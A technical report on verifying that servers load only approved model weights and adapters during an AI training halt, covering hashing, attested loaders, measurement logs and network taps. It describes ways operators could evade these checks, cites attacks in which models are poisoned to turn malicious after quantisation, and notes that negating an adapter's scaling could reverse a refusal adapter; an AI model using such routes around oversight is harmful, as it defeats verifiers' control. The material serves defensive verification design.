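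Models split across GPUs need a further rule, because a GPU that holds an eighth of a matrix cannot check its slice against a hash of the whole matrix. The registry could solve this by hashing every matrix in square tiles. With tiles of 512 × 512 weights, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 64 tiles, and each of eight GPUs would hold eight complete ones, whether the operator cut the matrix by rows or by columns. A 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits has about 267,000 tiles. Their hashes would take 8.5 megabytes, but the registry would need to store only the root hash.

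A canonical hash changes if any weight changes, however slightly, but it doesn't cover the tokenizer or the configuration, so the registry entry should include separate hashes for those. Each quantised copy counts as a new model because its numbers, and therefore its hash, are different. Like a file hash, a canonical hash can't detect changes the server makes to the weights after the check.

### Hashing the bytes on the accelerator

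Hashing the contents of the accelerator (the GPU or other AI chip) would also cover changes the server makes to the weights. It would reveal that a server had quantised the model on loading, or had passed one set of weights to the check and another to the accelerator. Shavit's proposal that chips record hashes of the weights they hold is an example of this approach.

However, the bytes in the accelerator's memory depend on details that have little to do with which model is running. When a model is split across GPUs, each one holds a different slice. An update to the serving engine may change how it pads or arranges the weights, which would make every expected hash out of date. vLLM also repeats any quantisation when it reloads a model, so the hash could change between loads unless the quantisation always gives exactly the same result. Hashing this memory also wouldn't cover the tokenizer,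 which normally runs on the server's main processor.

The authority could start from the approved weights, run the same loader with the same settings and calculate what the GPU should contain, rather than list all these hashes in advance. It would have to do this for each new combination of software and hardware.

### How many entries does one model need?

Suppose an operator serves one 70-billion-weight base model at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight, and runs each version on groups of four GPUs and on groups of eight. The table shows what the registry would have to hold under each choice of what to hash.

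| What the registry hashes | Entries for this model | What adds more entries |
|---|---|---|
| Published files | 3, or 9 if the operator also saves split copies for both layouts | Any repackaging |
| Canonical tensors | 3 | New precisions or methods of quantisation |
| Bytes on the accelerator | 6 roots, covering 36 GPU hashes | New layouts, GPU models and engine versions |

The 36 comes from three precisions, each with four slices in one layout and eight in the other. If the operator used two GPU models and three engine versions, and each combination arranged the weights differently, there would be 216 GPU hashes under 36 roots.

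Canonical tensors are the best basis for the main entry, because their hash changes if and only if the weights change. The entry could also include the hashes of known files, so that a server could check an ordinary download without unpacking it. Hashes of the accelerator's memory are more useful for occasional inspections than for identifying the model. The loading software would handle any changes the server makes to the weights, and it needs separate approval because it could alter weights that have passed the check. An entry could state which changes are allowed, for example "may quantise to 8 bits with this method".

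### Tying a quantised copy to its parent

An operator could present a newly trained model as a quantised copy of an approved one. Comparing the two hashes would not reveal this, because a real quantised copy also has a different hash from its parent. Claims made about the approved model at its release do not carry over to the copy either. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) binds every claim about a model to the exact bytes of one file, so that nobody can transfer the claim to another file. CoSAI likewise asks for a new signature on every fine-tuned or quantised copy, and suggests "signature chaining", which links each new signature to those of the models it came from.

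Sharif describes such a link in detail. The record for a quantised model would contain:

- the hash and signature of the full-precision parent
- the hash of the quantised file
- the method, and the name and hash of the conversion program
- for each layer, the hashes before and after conversion, with the largest error and the mean squared error
- the issuer's signature and the time

A verifier would reject the copy if the errors exceeded a limit set for that method. Unusually large errors in one layer might mean someone had tampered with it.

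The proposal has no official standing. Sharif submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, as an individual draft on 31 March 2026. Anyone can submit such a draft, and its "Standards Track" label is only the status Sharif hopes it will reach. It expired on 2 October 2026, apparently without a new version. Its sample record also gives an impossible pair of numbers, a largest error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003. The mean squared error can never exceed the square of the largest error, which here is 0.00000144. The figures are only illustrative, but a program that checked them against this limit would reject the record.

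Error limits are also a weak defence against an operator who wants to hide training. Quantisation to 4 bits allows only 16 values in each small group of weights, so rounding errors are fairly large, and fine-tuning often changes weights by less. An operator could therefore train the model, quantise the result and stay within the limit. A tighter limit might exclude legitimate copies, because methods such as GPTQ deliberately round some weights to a value other than the nearest to keep the layer's output accurate.

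### Approving a copy by repeating the conversion

The authority can avoid error limits if it can repeat the conversion. It runs the declared program on the approved parent with the declared settings and hashes the output. If the hash matches that of the operator's copy, the copy came from the parent by that conversion and contains no other training. The authority doesn't have to trust the operator for this, but it does need access to the parent's weights. If the model is secret, the operator might have to repeat the conversion under supervision.

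The converter has to be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, bit for bit. If even one weight out of 70 billion rounds differently, the hashes no longer match, and the authority cannot tell from the hashes whether the cause was rounding or deliberate training.

Conversions that repackage a model's weights without changing them are easy to repeat. Tinfoil (2026), which serves models from secure hardware, has built one such converter, called Modelwrap. It downloads a fixed version of a model from Hugging Face, checks the files against the site's checksums and puts them into a standard folder structure. It then packs them into a read-only disk image and computes a Merkle root. Anyone can repeat the process for a public model and compare the roots. Tinfoil's builds took about four minutes for a 183-gigabyte model and 13 minutes for a 554-gigabyte one. With canonical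 hashing, such a conversion would not need a new registry entry, because the tensors don't change.

Simple quantisation is also repeatable if the program rounds each weight, or each small group of weights, by a fixed rule. More elaborate methods run sample text through the model to find which weights matter most, so the authority would need the same text, settings and random seed to repeat the conversion. Sharif's record has no separate fields for these, so it would not always contain enough information.

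Two computers can get different results from identical inputs because they add numbers in a different order. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, and different GPU models or software versions may split them differently. A difference in the last digit can then change the value a weight rounds to. The declaration should therefore also specify the hardware and software version, unless the converter's developers have made the order of every sum explicit.

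Compiled engines are the hardest case. NVIDIA warns that random variation in timing tests can lead TensorRT to choose different operations when it builds the same model twice. Developers can lock these choices with an editable timing cache, but the authority would still have to test whether the finished files match byte for byte. An engine also contains executable code, so approving one means approving a program along with the weights. NVIDIA compares loading an engine from an untrusted source to running an untrusted program.

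It would be easier to approve the engine and the weights separately. TensorRT can build an engine without weights and has a function for replacing the weights in an existing engine. The authority could approve the empty engine as software and check the weights against the registry before the server inserts them. An operator could use the same function to replace approved weights later, so the check would have to run every time the function is used.

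Successfully repeating a conversion proves where a copy came from, but the copy may still behave differently from its parent. Sharif cites research in which attackers prepared models that seemed harmless at full precision but behaved maliciously after quantisation, with a success rate of 88.7%. An honest converter would reproduce the malicious copy exactly. If approval depends on tests of the model's behaviour, testers should examine each quantised version too.

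### What should an adapter entry contain?

None of these formats has a record designed for adapters. Tan and colleagues include adapters in the files that need verified claims, but their list of claims omits the base model's hash. OMS could be used to sign an adapter's folder like any other, but the signature would not limit how a server may use the adapter.

The weights of an adapter do not determine its effect. In practice, LoRA multiplies the adapter's contribution by a scaling factor, which the earlier formula left out:

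W′ = W + (α/r)AB

Here r is the rank and α is a number in the adapter's configuration file. With r = 16 and α = 32, the factor is 2. Changing α to 320 would make the adapter act ten times as strongly without changing the hash of A and B. A negative α would subtract the adapter's effect, which might turn an adapter trained to refuse dangerous requests into one that encourages the model to answer them. One variant of LoRA divides by the square root of r instead, which gives a factor of 8 for the original r and α, so the entry has to state the formula as well.

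The table shows a possible entry for the 34-megabyte adapter from the earlier example.

| Part of the entry | Example | Change it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter weights | Canonical hash of every tensor in the file | Further training |
| Rank and scaling | r = 16, α = 32, factor α/r | A stronger, weaker or reversed effect |
| Target matrices | Four named matrices in each of 32 layers | Use of only part of the adapter |
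| Base model | Canonical hash of the approved base | Use on another model |
| Permitted uses | May run on approved 8-bit copies; no merging; no combining | Uses that nobody has reviewed |

The hash must cover every tensor in the file because some adapter files hold more than the small matrices A and B. Developers sometimes add complete replacements for certain layers, such as the token embedding layer. These replacements can be far larger than the rest of the adapter and can change the model more.

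The base model's hash matters because an adapter is only a set of changes to a base model's weights. It fits any model whose matrices have the right shape, including a fine-tuned copy of the original base, and the result could behave in ways that neither the adapter's developer nor the authority has seen. Configuration files usually identify the base by name, which is no more reliable than the names customers use to request adapters. The registry should combine all the parts into one record and use that record's hash as the adapter's identifier, so that changing any part produces an identifier that is not on the list.

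Quantised bases can multiply the number of entries a registry needs, depending on how entries identify the base. A company with 1,000 adapters and three precisions of the base would need up to 3,000 entries if each one named an exact base, but only 1,000 if each named the full-precision parent and covered its approved quantised copies. Naming the parent seems reasonable for a training halt, since quantising the base involves no new training. An authority worried about particular abilities might want to test each adapter with each version of the base.

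The server also has to compare the settings in use with those approved in the registry entry. vLLM has an option to apply an adapter to only some of its target matrices, and a check that read only the adapter's files would not detect that the option was in use.

### Merged and combined adapters

A merged model needs its own entry, but much of it may be unchanged from the base model. In the earlier example, merging changes 128 matrices and every other tensor keeps its old hash, so a list of tensor hashes would show exactly which parts had changed. If the base and the adapter were both already on the allowlist, the authority could then approve the merged model by repeating the merge.

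The merge has to follow a fixed rule because each element of AB is a sum of r products, and the result depends on the order of addition and on when the program rounds. An operator who merges and then quantises also gets different weights from one who quantises the base and adds the adapter separately, even when both start from the same files.

Some servers merge an adapter into the base model temporarily, then subtract it to recover the base. Rounding can leave the recovered weights different from the originals. For example, if a bfloat16 weight is exactly 1 and the adapter adds 0.003, the sum rounds back to 1. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997, which rounds to about 0.9961. The base no longer matches its approved hash, even though nobody has trained it. Such a server should instead restore the base from a clean copy.

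A server can also apply several adapters to one request:

W′ = W + s₁A₁B₁ + s₂A₂B₂

where s₁ and s₂ are their scaling factors. The registry could not list every combination. A thousand adapters form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, and an operator can vary the scaling factors within each group as well.

A combination of adapters is mathematically a single adapter. Placing A₁ and A₂ side by side, and B₁ above B₂, gives one adapter whose rank is the sum of the two ranks. Sixteen adapters of rank 16 can therefore do whatever one adapter of rank 256 can. If the authority examined small adapters less strictly than large ones, an operator could train a large one, cut it into small pieces and have each piece approved. The safest default is to forbid combinations except the few that customers need, and to give each of those its own entry listing the adapters and their scaling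 factors. The authority could instead mark some adapters as suitable for combining and limit their total rank and scaling, but it would then be approving models that nobody had tested.

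## How can a server prove that it loads only listed weights?

A verifier needs evidence beyond the operator's assurance that every server checks its weights against the allowlist. Attestation can supply evidence, but an ordinary attestation report covers only what a machine loaded at startup, and a server usually reads its weights from disk later.

The strongest forms of attestation use a confidential virtual machine (VM), a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The operator's other programs, including the hypervisor that starts and stops VMs, cannot read this memory or change it unnoticed. Intel (2025) says that in its version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), most of a VM's code and data arrives after launch. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a draft led by the US non-profit MITRE, Spina, Warner and colleagues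 (2026) warn that a machine can pass its check at boot and then load unauthorised code without anyone noticing.

### One model with a fixed root hash

Tinfoil closes this gap for a single model with Modelwrap, its tool for packing weights into a read-only disk image. The processor doesn't measure the weights at boot. It measures a commitment to them, together with the code that enforces the commitment:

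1. Modelwrap computes a Merkle root of the disk image from blocks of 4 kilobytes. Its hash tree combines 128 hashes at a time instead of two, because 128 hashes of 32 bytes fill another block.
2. Tinfoil writes the root hash into a configuration file, and adds the hash of that file to the settings that the kernel (the core of the operating system) receives when it starts.
3. At boot, the processor measures the firmware, the kernel and these settings. Its signed report therefore covers the root hash indirectly.
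4. The VM compares the configuration file with the measured hash and makes the disk image available to the inference server.
5. Whenever the server reads a block of weights, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes the block and checks it against the tree, up to the root. If the check fails, the server gets a read error instead of data.

The signed report shows that the machine cannot read altered weights from that disk. This is nearly as useful as proof that the weights are in memory, which the report doesn't provide. The inference server needs no changes, and the mechanism is mature, having protected system files on Android phones since 2013.

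A simpler design would check a signature on the model's files once, before loading them. Tinfoil rejects this because a malicious hypervisor could change the disk after the check. Under a training halt, the operator controls the hypervisor, so the verifier would have the same worry.

Tinfoil sells access to models that run on these machines, and the performance figures are its own. In tests on three models of between 549 megabytes and 554 gigabytes, the hash tree added about 0.8% to the size of the image. This matches the design, since each 4,096-byte block needs a 32-byte hash (0.78%) and the upper levels of the tree are tiny. A 140-gigabyte model would need about 1.1 gigabytes of hashes. With a fast disk and nothing in the cache, reading the files took about 80% longer with verification than without. Tinfoil expects improvements in Linux 6.19 to speed up these reads by about 35%. Once the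 weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer affects the model's speed.

### From a fixed root to a signed list

Modelwrap's approach allows some hot-swapping. An operator could pack a base model and 1,000 adapters into images that the VM commits to at boot. At 34 megabytes each, the adapters would add only 34 gigabytes. The server could then switch among the adapters freely, because dm-verity would check every read.

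Each new adapter changes the root hash, which changes the configuration file and therefore the boot measurement. To update a model's weights, a Tinfoil customer has to prepare a new package, edit the configuration, publish a new release and deploy it. That is fine for a base model that changes every few months, but a provider whose customers upload adapters all day would be restarting its servers constantly.

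The operator can avoid this by attesting a loader instead of a fixed root. The loader is a small program that contains the registry's public key, which can be used to check the registry's signatures but not to forge them. The boot measurement covers the loader's code and the key, and neither changes when the registry adds or removes an entry. So the verifier would need to approve the loader only once, even if the list changed every day.

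Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends a similar design for a different purpose, keeping a company's weights and its users' data secret. In that design, the protected program is a loader that contains nothing specific to one model, so it can serve many models and rarely needs to change. Because a measurement is only a hash, any verifier also needs a way to know what the program behind it does. The paper suggests opening the source code to all parties and using a reproducible build, so that each party can compile the program and compare the result with the published one.

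Linux already includes a basic form of such a loader, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* explains that IMA can check a file's signature before any program reads the file, and deny access if the check fails. IMA also keeps a blacklist of revoked keys and hashes. A registry could sign every approved adapter file, and servers could enforce the signatures with software they already have. openEuler, a version of Linux, comes closer to an allowlist because it can load whole lists of approved hashes into the kernel. openEuler's *Kernel Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA)* gives a maximum size of 64 megabytes, enough for about two million 32-byte hashes, or somewhat fewer once the lists' own structure is counted.

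These tools hash files as stored, so they would treat a repackaged adapter as unknown. They also cannot check that an adapter is running on its approved base model or with its approved scaling factor. A loader for AI models would have to add both checks.

Current practice is far from this. Red Hat (2026) describes adapters reaching production servers through Hugging Face, S3 storage and container images. It also says that nobody scans or signs them as they would an ordinary program. That is probably true of most adapters, but it is an exaggeration, since NVIDIA uses tools for signing models.

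### What the loader would do

No published system appears to combine all these parts for adapters. A loader could work as follows when a customer requests an adapter that the server doesn't yet hold:

1. Obtain the current allowlist and check its signature, version number and expiry date.
2. Copy the adapter into the VM's protected memory and compute its canonical hash there.
3. Find the adapter's entry, and compare its rank, scaling factor and target matrices with the settings the serving engine is about to use.
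4. Check that the base model in memory is one that the entry permits.
5. Write a log line that records the adapter, the base model, the version of the list and the time.
6. Add the hash of this log line to a running measurement.
7. Release the adapter to the serving engine, which copies it to the GPU.

If a check fails, the loader refuses the adapter and logs the refusal. The base model goes through the same process, except for the adapter-specific steps. If the registry signs a Merkle root, the loader doesn't need to store the whole list. The operator can instead supply a single entry with its connecting hashes, which take up 640 bytes for a list of a million entries.

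Obtaining the current list is difficult because the operator controls the server's disk and network, and perhaps its clock. The operator could give the loader last month's list, which would still have a valid signature but might include an adapter that the authority has since withdrawn. Encrypting the list wouldn't help, because the host could restore an older copy without breaking the encryption. Tinfoil warns that the encrypted disks it offers for customers' data have this weakness.

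The loader could instead send the registry a random number and wait for a signed reply that contains the number and the latest version of the list. An old reply would contain the wrong number. If no valid reply came within a set time, the loader would stop accepting new adapters.

### A measurement that can only grow

The running measurement has to be somewhere that the operator cannot edit. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with special registers for this purpose. Software cannot write a value of its choice into such a register. It can only extend it:

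M′ = H(M ‖ h)

Here M is the register's current value, h is the hash of the new log line, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The result, M′, replaces M. As Arthur and Challener point out in *Platform Configuration Registers*, nobody can remove a measurement once it is in the register, because H is one-way.

Confidential VMs can have similar registers. Sathyanarayanan (2025), in a proposed change to Linux, likens the run-time registers in Intel TDX to those of a TPM. TDX has four of these registers, according to the Linux kernel documentation (2025). Each holds 48 bytes, and writing to one extends it instead of overwriting it. Ortiz (2024), in *tsm*, another proposal for Linux, lists Arm's and RISC-V's designs as having such registers too. The list doesn't include AMD's confidential VMs, which are among those that Tinfoil uses. On AMD, a software TPM could do the same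 job if it ran inside the VM at a higher privilege level than the serving engine.

The table shows the register after a server has loaded one base model and two adapters.

| Log line | What it records | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | The VM has just started | M₀ = 0 |
| 1 | Base model, list version 412 | M₁ = H(M₀ ‖ h₁) |
| 2 | Adapter A on that base, list version 412 | M₂ = H(M₁ ‖ h₂) |
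| 3 | Adapter B on that base, list version 413 | M₃ = H(M₂ ‖ h₃) |

To check the server, the verifier sends it a random number. The server replies with the log and a quote, which is a signed report that contains the random number, the boot measurements and the register's value, M₃. On Intel's machines, a separate protected program usually signs the quote with a key that Intel has certified. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the boot measurements belong to the approved loader. It then replays the log by starting from zero and hashing each line in order, and compares the result with M₃. Finally, it looks up each adapter in the version of the list given on that adapter's log line.

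Suppose the operator deletes line 2 to hide adapter A. The replay then gives H(M₁ ‖ h₃), which doesn't match the signed value. The operator can't find a substitute line that restores the match without breaking the hash function, and can't return the register to an earlier value without restarting the VM.

### Lessons from Linux's own logs

IMA has kept logs of this kind for years, and its developers have run into practical problems that a log of weights would share. For example, a busy server may load another file while the TPM is signing the quote, so the log and the signed register value may not quite match. The IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* explains that the kernel always writes the log line before it extends the register, so the log may have a few extra lines but is never missing any. The verifier replays lines until the result matches the quote and ignores the rest until the next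 check. It can also save the last value it verified and replay only the new lines next time.

The IMA documentation estimates that a sensible policy produces a log of about 5,000 lines at boot and perhaps 100,000 over time. A server with eight GPUs, each switching models 900 times an hour as in Aegaeon's example schedule, would write 172,800 lines a day. At 200 bytes per line, that is 35 megabytes, which is easy to store on disk. But IMA keeps its log in the kernel's memory, and the Linux kernel documentation's *IMA Measurements Export and Delete* says this can become a problem as records accumulate. The loader would need to move old lines elsewhere, which is safe because the register exposes any later change to them.

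A server can write fewer log lines. By default, IMA doesn't measure a file again if it has already seen the same hash, so its log shows which files a machine has used but not how often. That may be enough for a training halt. openEuler can go further and record only files whose hashes are missing from the approved list. A fully compliant server would then have an almost empty log, and the verifier would learn nothing about which customers were active. But if the authority withdrew an approved adapter, it couldn't tell from the log which servers had used it.

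This is also a reason to keep a log even when the loader already refuses everything that isn't on the list. Another reason is that the loader may have a bug, and a full log lets the verifier look for unlisted adapters that the loader failed to refuse.

A full log reveals details of an operator's business, such as which customers' adapters are popular and when. To limit such disclosure in attestation generally, Spina and colleagues suggest checking the evidence inside the protected machine, or right next to it, and sending out only a signed verdict. For load logs, an approved program on the operator's premises would replay the log and report whether every line passed. The verifier would have to trust this program as much as the loader, so the program would also need to be part of the measured software.

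Restarting a VM returns its register to its initial value, so an operator could restart one to get rid of an embarrassing log before the next report was due. The verifier would see that a new chain had begun, but not what the old one contained. It could demand a final quote before every planned restart and investigate if one was missing. Linux can also start a new kernel without resetting the TPM, and the IMA documentation warns that the system may lose log lines written during the changeover. If that happens, the replay fails even without tampering.

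### Between the check and the use

If a loader hashes and approves a file on disk, and the serving engine then opens the file again, the operator could replace the file in between. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. IMA marks the log when one program opens a file for writing while another has it open for reading, since the contents may no longer match the recorded hash. According to its documentation, though, IMA will not detect an attack that changes memory after a file has been accessed.

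Modelwrap narrows the gap by checking each block as the server reads it. For adapters, the loader can copy the file into the VM's memory, hash the copy, and pass that same copy to the engine as read-only data. If the operator later changes the original on disk, the engine is unaffected because nothing reads that file again.

Hashing weights once in main memory suits systems such as S-LoRA and Aegaeon, which repeatedly copy the same weights from there to the GPU. If that memory is inside the confidential VM and nothing can write to it after the weights are hashed, that hash covers every later copy. The loader has to hash the weights again only if it deletes its copy and fetches a new one.

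An adapter's weights can still change after they are loaded onto the GPU. S-LoRA's memory pool has to stay writable, so the engine could overwrite an adapter's pages with different weights. The loader proves which weights went into the pool, but the verifier has to rely on the engine not to change them afterward. The engine must therefore be part of the measured software, and each new version needs approval. A provider could find this more of a nuisance than the allowlist. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, a guide to running models in confidential VMs, any change to the inference server, the drivers or the relevant settings changes the measurements. Someone must approve the new measurements before the server can get its decryption keys back.

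The loader should also be isolated from the engine, which is a large program that handles untrusted input. If the two shared memory, an attacker who exploited a bug in the engine through a malicious prompt or adapter file could log an approved hash while loading something else. The quote would still pass verification, because its measurements were taken before the attack. Running the loader with higher privileges than the engine would prevent the engine from tampering with it, although a compromised engine could still misuse the weights it already had.

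### Extending the protection to the GPU

A confidential VM protects the main processor's memory, but the model runs on a GPU, which is a separate device. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring an accelerator inside the protected area.

An accelerator with its own isolation, encryption and attestation, such as Nvidia's H100, can act as a second protected environment. The VM decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them with a key it shares with the GPU, and sends them across. In Nvidia's version, they pass through a "bounce buffer", a staging area between the VM and the GPU. The operator could disrupt the transfer but couldn't substitute its own weights without the key. This arrangement works well with an allowlist because the loader has access to the decrypted weights just before they leave the VM.

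Pattern Labs and Anthropic also mention a stricter version for these accelerators, in which the weights stay encrypted until they reach the GPU and the main processor only passes them along. This is better for secrecy but worse for an allowlist, because a loader on the main processor couldn't hash weights it can't read, so the GPU would have to check them.

For accelerators without such features, the operator can extend the VM's protection to the accelerator. Either hardware or the hypervisor gives the VM exclusive access to the accelerator, or the whole VM, including the attached accelerator, is treated as the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that this protection is imperfect because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. They worry mainly that someone could read the data, but for an allowlist the bigger danger is that someone could change it.

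If a GPU is unprotected, an attacker who controls the host's software can alter data in the transfer buffers, access the GPU's memory directly, or run programs on the GPU that reach into another program's memory (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, *SAGE*, 2023). Any of these would let an operator swap the weights after the loader had approved them.

SAGE is designed to secure GPUs that lack the H100's protections, using software alone. A trusted program on the main processor sends the GPU a random challenge, and a function on the GPU answers with a checksum of its own code. The function keeps the whole GPU busy and is as fast as its designers could make it, so a tampered version would give a wrong answer or a late one. If the answer is right and on time, the program and the GPU agree on a key, and from then on the GPU accepts only commands authenticated with that key. Ivanov and colleagues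 made this work on Nvidia's A100, an older GPU without the H100's protections.

However, SAGE assumes that the trusted program knows the exact GPU model and its clock speed, and that the attacker is remote and can change only software. Under a training halt, the party under suspicion owns the machine and could install a faster GPU, then use the time saved to forge the checksum. SAGE might still help on older chips if inspectors had examined and sealed the hardware.

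### What the GPU's own report covers

An H100 can sign an attestation report about its own software, but the report doesn't cover the model it runs. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes the driver and firmware versions, whether the measurements match NVIDIA's reference values, and whether the report is fresh. A GPU could pass all these checks while running a model that isn't on the allowlist.

The "driver" entry is also easy to misread. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user was surprised that the GPU still passed attestation after they modified the driver's kernel module, the part that runs inside the operating system. A reply explains that the GPU signs measurements of its firmware, including the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but that NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the kernel driver. All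 weights pass through the driver on their way to the GPU, so a modified driver could accept approved weights from the loader and send different ones. The main processor therefore has to include the driver in what it measures when the VM starts.

A verifier needs evidence about both the VM and the GPU, and some assurance that they are working together. In Intel's design, a service run by Intel checks the VM and a separate service run by NVIDIA checks the GPU. Tinfoil links the two more simply by having the VM check each GPU's report while starting up and abort if one fails. The code that does this is measured, so anyone who verifies the VM's report also knows that the GPUs passed.

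Large models complicate this further because they run on several GPUs at once, which exchange data over fast direct links. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave these links out of their analysis, but enforcing an allowlist would require protecting them too. Otherwise, an operator could use them to feed weights to a GPU from outside the VM.

### Routes around the loader

Even with sound hardware, the loader is useful only if all weights go through it. The measured software must therefore leave out functions such as vLLM's run-time loading commands and resolvers, or route them through the loader. The setup in NVIDIA's guide also disables remote login, which would let an administrator bypass these controls.

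Encrypting the approved weights doesn't prove that a server loads only those weights. The design in NVIDIA's guide releases decryption keys only to machines with approved measurements, so an unapproved machine can't read a protected model. But encryption doesn't prevent an operator from loading its own unlisted model, since that requires no key from anyone else.

Some techniques that make clusters efficient create less obvious routes for unlisted weights to be loaded. When LoRAServe copies an adapter between servers, the receiving loader has to check it again or confirm that the sender is an attested machine. Toppings first uses an adapter on the CPU, so the loader must finish its checks before then, not just before copying it to the GPU.

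An operator could also change a model's behaviour without loading any weights. In prefix tuning, developers train a short sequence of key and value vectors, which they can place in the KV cache before a customer's prompt. Many servers accept caches from other machines when prefill and decoding run separately. A trained prefix sent to such a server would look like ordinary cached text and would enter without passing through the loader. Attested servers could avoid this by accepting caches only from other attested servers.

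The simplest way to bypass the loader is to use a different machine. Attestation can show that a particular VM runs the approved loader, but not that the operator has no other VMs. Tinfoil protects its customers from unverified machines with an attested router that forwards requests only to servers whose measurements match a published release, and repeats the check periodically. This guarantees that a customer's request reaches an approved server, but it doesn't limit what the company's other GPUs do.

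For a training halt, the verifier would need a list of every declared GPU and a regular report from each one. Certificates can identify the GPUs, so the verifier could match reports to the list and ask about any GPU that stopped reporting. It would also need to compare successive reports from the same VM. If the previous register value and the new log lines together produce the current value, the VM has not restarted between reports. A mismatch would show when the operator could have run something else on the GPU.

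All this evidence depends on the signing keys inside the chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the cloud provider responsible for guaranteeing that the keys have not leaked and that the hardware measures correctly. A customer may accept that, but under a halt the provider could be the operator whose compliance is in question. Amazon, for example, supplies both the cloud and the attestation hardware for AWS Nitro, so it would in effect be vouching for itself. If a physical attack extracted the keys from the attestation hardware, an operator could sign a valid report for a machine running anything.

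## Can compliance be checked without trusting the operator's chips?

A verifier can rely on an attested loader only if they trust the processor that signs its reports. Rival states may not trust it, because each might suspect the other's chip makers of building in a back door. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that keys could also be stolen from GPUs.

### The case for better chips

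One response is to build chips that both sides can trust, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Monitoring inside the chip gives the most complete view of what the chip does, and they expect it could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. Some of the necessary features are already common because companies want them for their own security. A workload certificate signed by such a chip could link an answer to the hashes of the base model and adapter that produced it, so nobody would have to repeat the computation.

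Besides disguised weights, they name several other difficulties. Someone would have to confirm that the manufactured chip matches its published design. Engineers still need to develop open, well-tested designs for the security features, and manufacturers would then have to adopt them. Insecure chips already in use might need replacing, which would be a serious drawback for a halt that has to cover today's clusters.

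Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, including network taps, power sensors and whistleblower programmes, rather than relying on chips alone. They expect that operators could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a way to check model files when everyone trusts the chip vendor. The researchers ran a base model with one fixed adapter inside a confidential VM. The system loaded exactly the bytes it had checked, and the adapter's owner released the decryption key only after verifying the software. In 400 test dialogues, the answers matched those of an unprotected program in the same VM token for token, and the service took 0.9% longer. That figure excludes any slowdown from the confidential VM itself, and everything ran on a CPU. The cloud machine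 also reported that its security components were out of date, so the researchers had to relax their policy to accept it, which a rival state might refuse to do.

### Evidence from the cables

The main alternative is to collect evidence outside the chips. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI, Cankaya argues that researchers should largely give up on AI chips that two rival states both trust. He points out that a saboteur can alter a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no circuits and is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

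In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own computers, plus some simple optical parts that both can inspect:

1. The operator divides its accelerators into groups of perhaps a few hundred. Each group can exchange data with the outside only through monitored links.
2. A network tap on each link copies the traffic and hashes it in batches of packets, without interpreting the contents.
3. The operator and the verifier both receive and store the hashes. The operator recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure the tap isn't leaking anything else.
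4. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it, along with a manifest that states what each stretch of traffic was.
5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must bring the matching data to a sealed room in its own data centre.
6. At least three sets of computers in the room check the data against the hashes and repeat the computation. The operator trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last. A verdict leaves the room only if all the sets agree.

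The verifier receives only hashes and verdicts, never the traffic or the weights. If the operator can't produce data that matches a hash, the operator fails the check outright. If the repeated computation gives a different result, the two sides investigate, since the cause could be a technical fault.

The computers in the room have to be fast enough to run large models, but fast processors are too complex to secure fully. So in Cankaya's design, a small trusted device sends the inputs to an ordinary GPU but withholds the output that the operator claimed. A sabotaged GPU can't fake a match without knowing the claimed output.

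The design assumes an operator that wants to cheat without getting caught. Such an operator has to pass every check, because a single failure exposes it. It also can't change the record afterwards, so the verifier can re-examine old traffic with better software.

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He presents it as a draft that needs criticism on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory. One part, a hard-wired device that removes hidden signals from network packets, doesn't exist yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which he wrote with four colleagues, covers the taps in more detail.

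### Where an allowlist fits

The working paper includes a list of approved models among the rules that the system could enforce. Cankaya considers checking whether a model is on the list clear-cut, unlike judging whether it should be. He doesn't discuss adapters, but two checks would extend the design to them.

The first check is that every file of weights entering a group matches a registry entry. The computers in the sealed room reassemble the file, compute its canonical hash and look that up in the registry. The verifier can't compare the tap's hashes with the registry directly, because each one covers an arbitrary slice of traffic. The manifest can mark which stretches of traffic are files, so that the verifier can find them.

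The second check is that a replay must reproduce the output using the base model and adapter named in the manifest. Only a replay can test the operator's claim about which adapter served a request, because the file check shows just what entered the group. Once an adapter is in a server's main memory, a system like S-LoRA can copy it to the GPU thousands of times without any of those loads crossing a tap. An adapter trained inside the group would never have entered through a tap at all.

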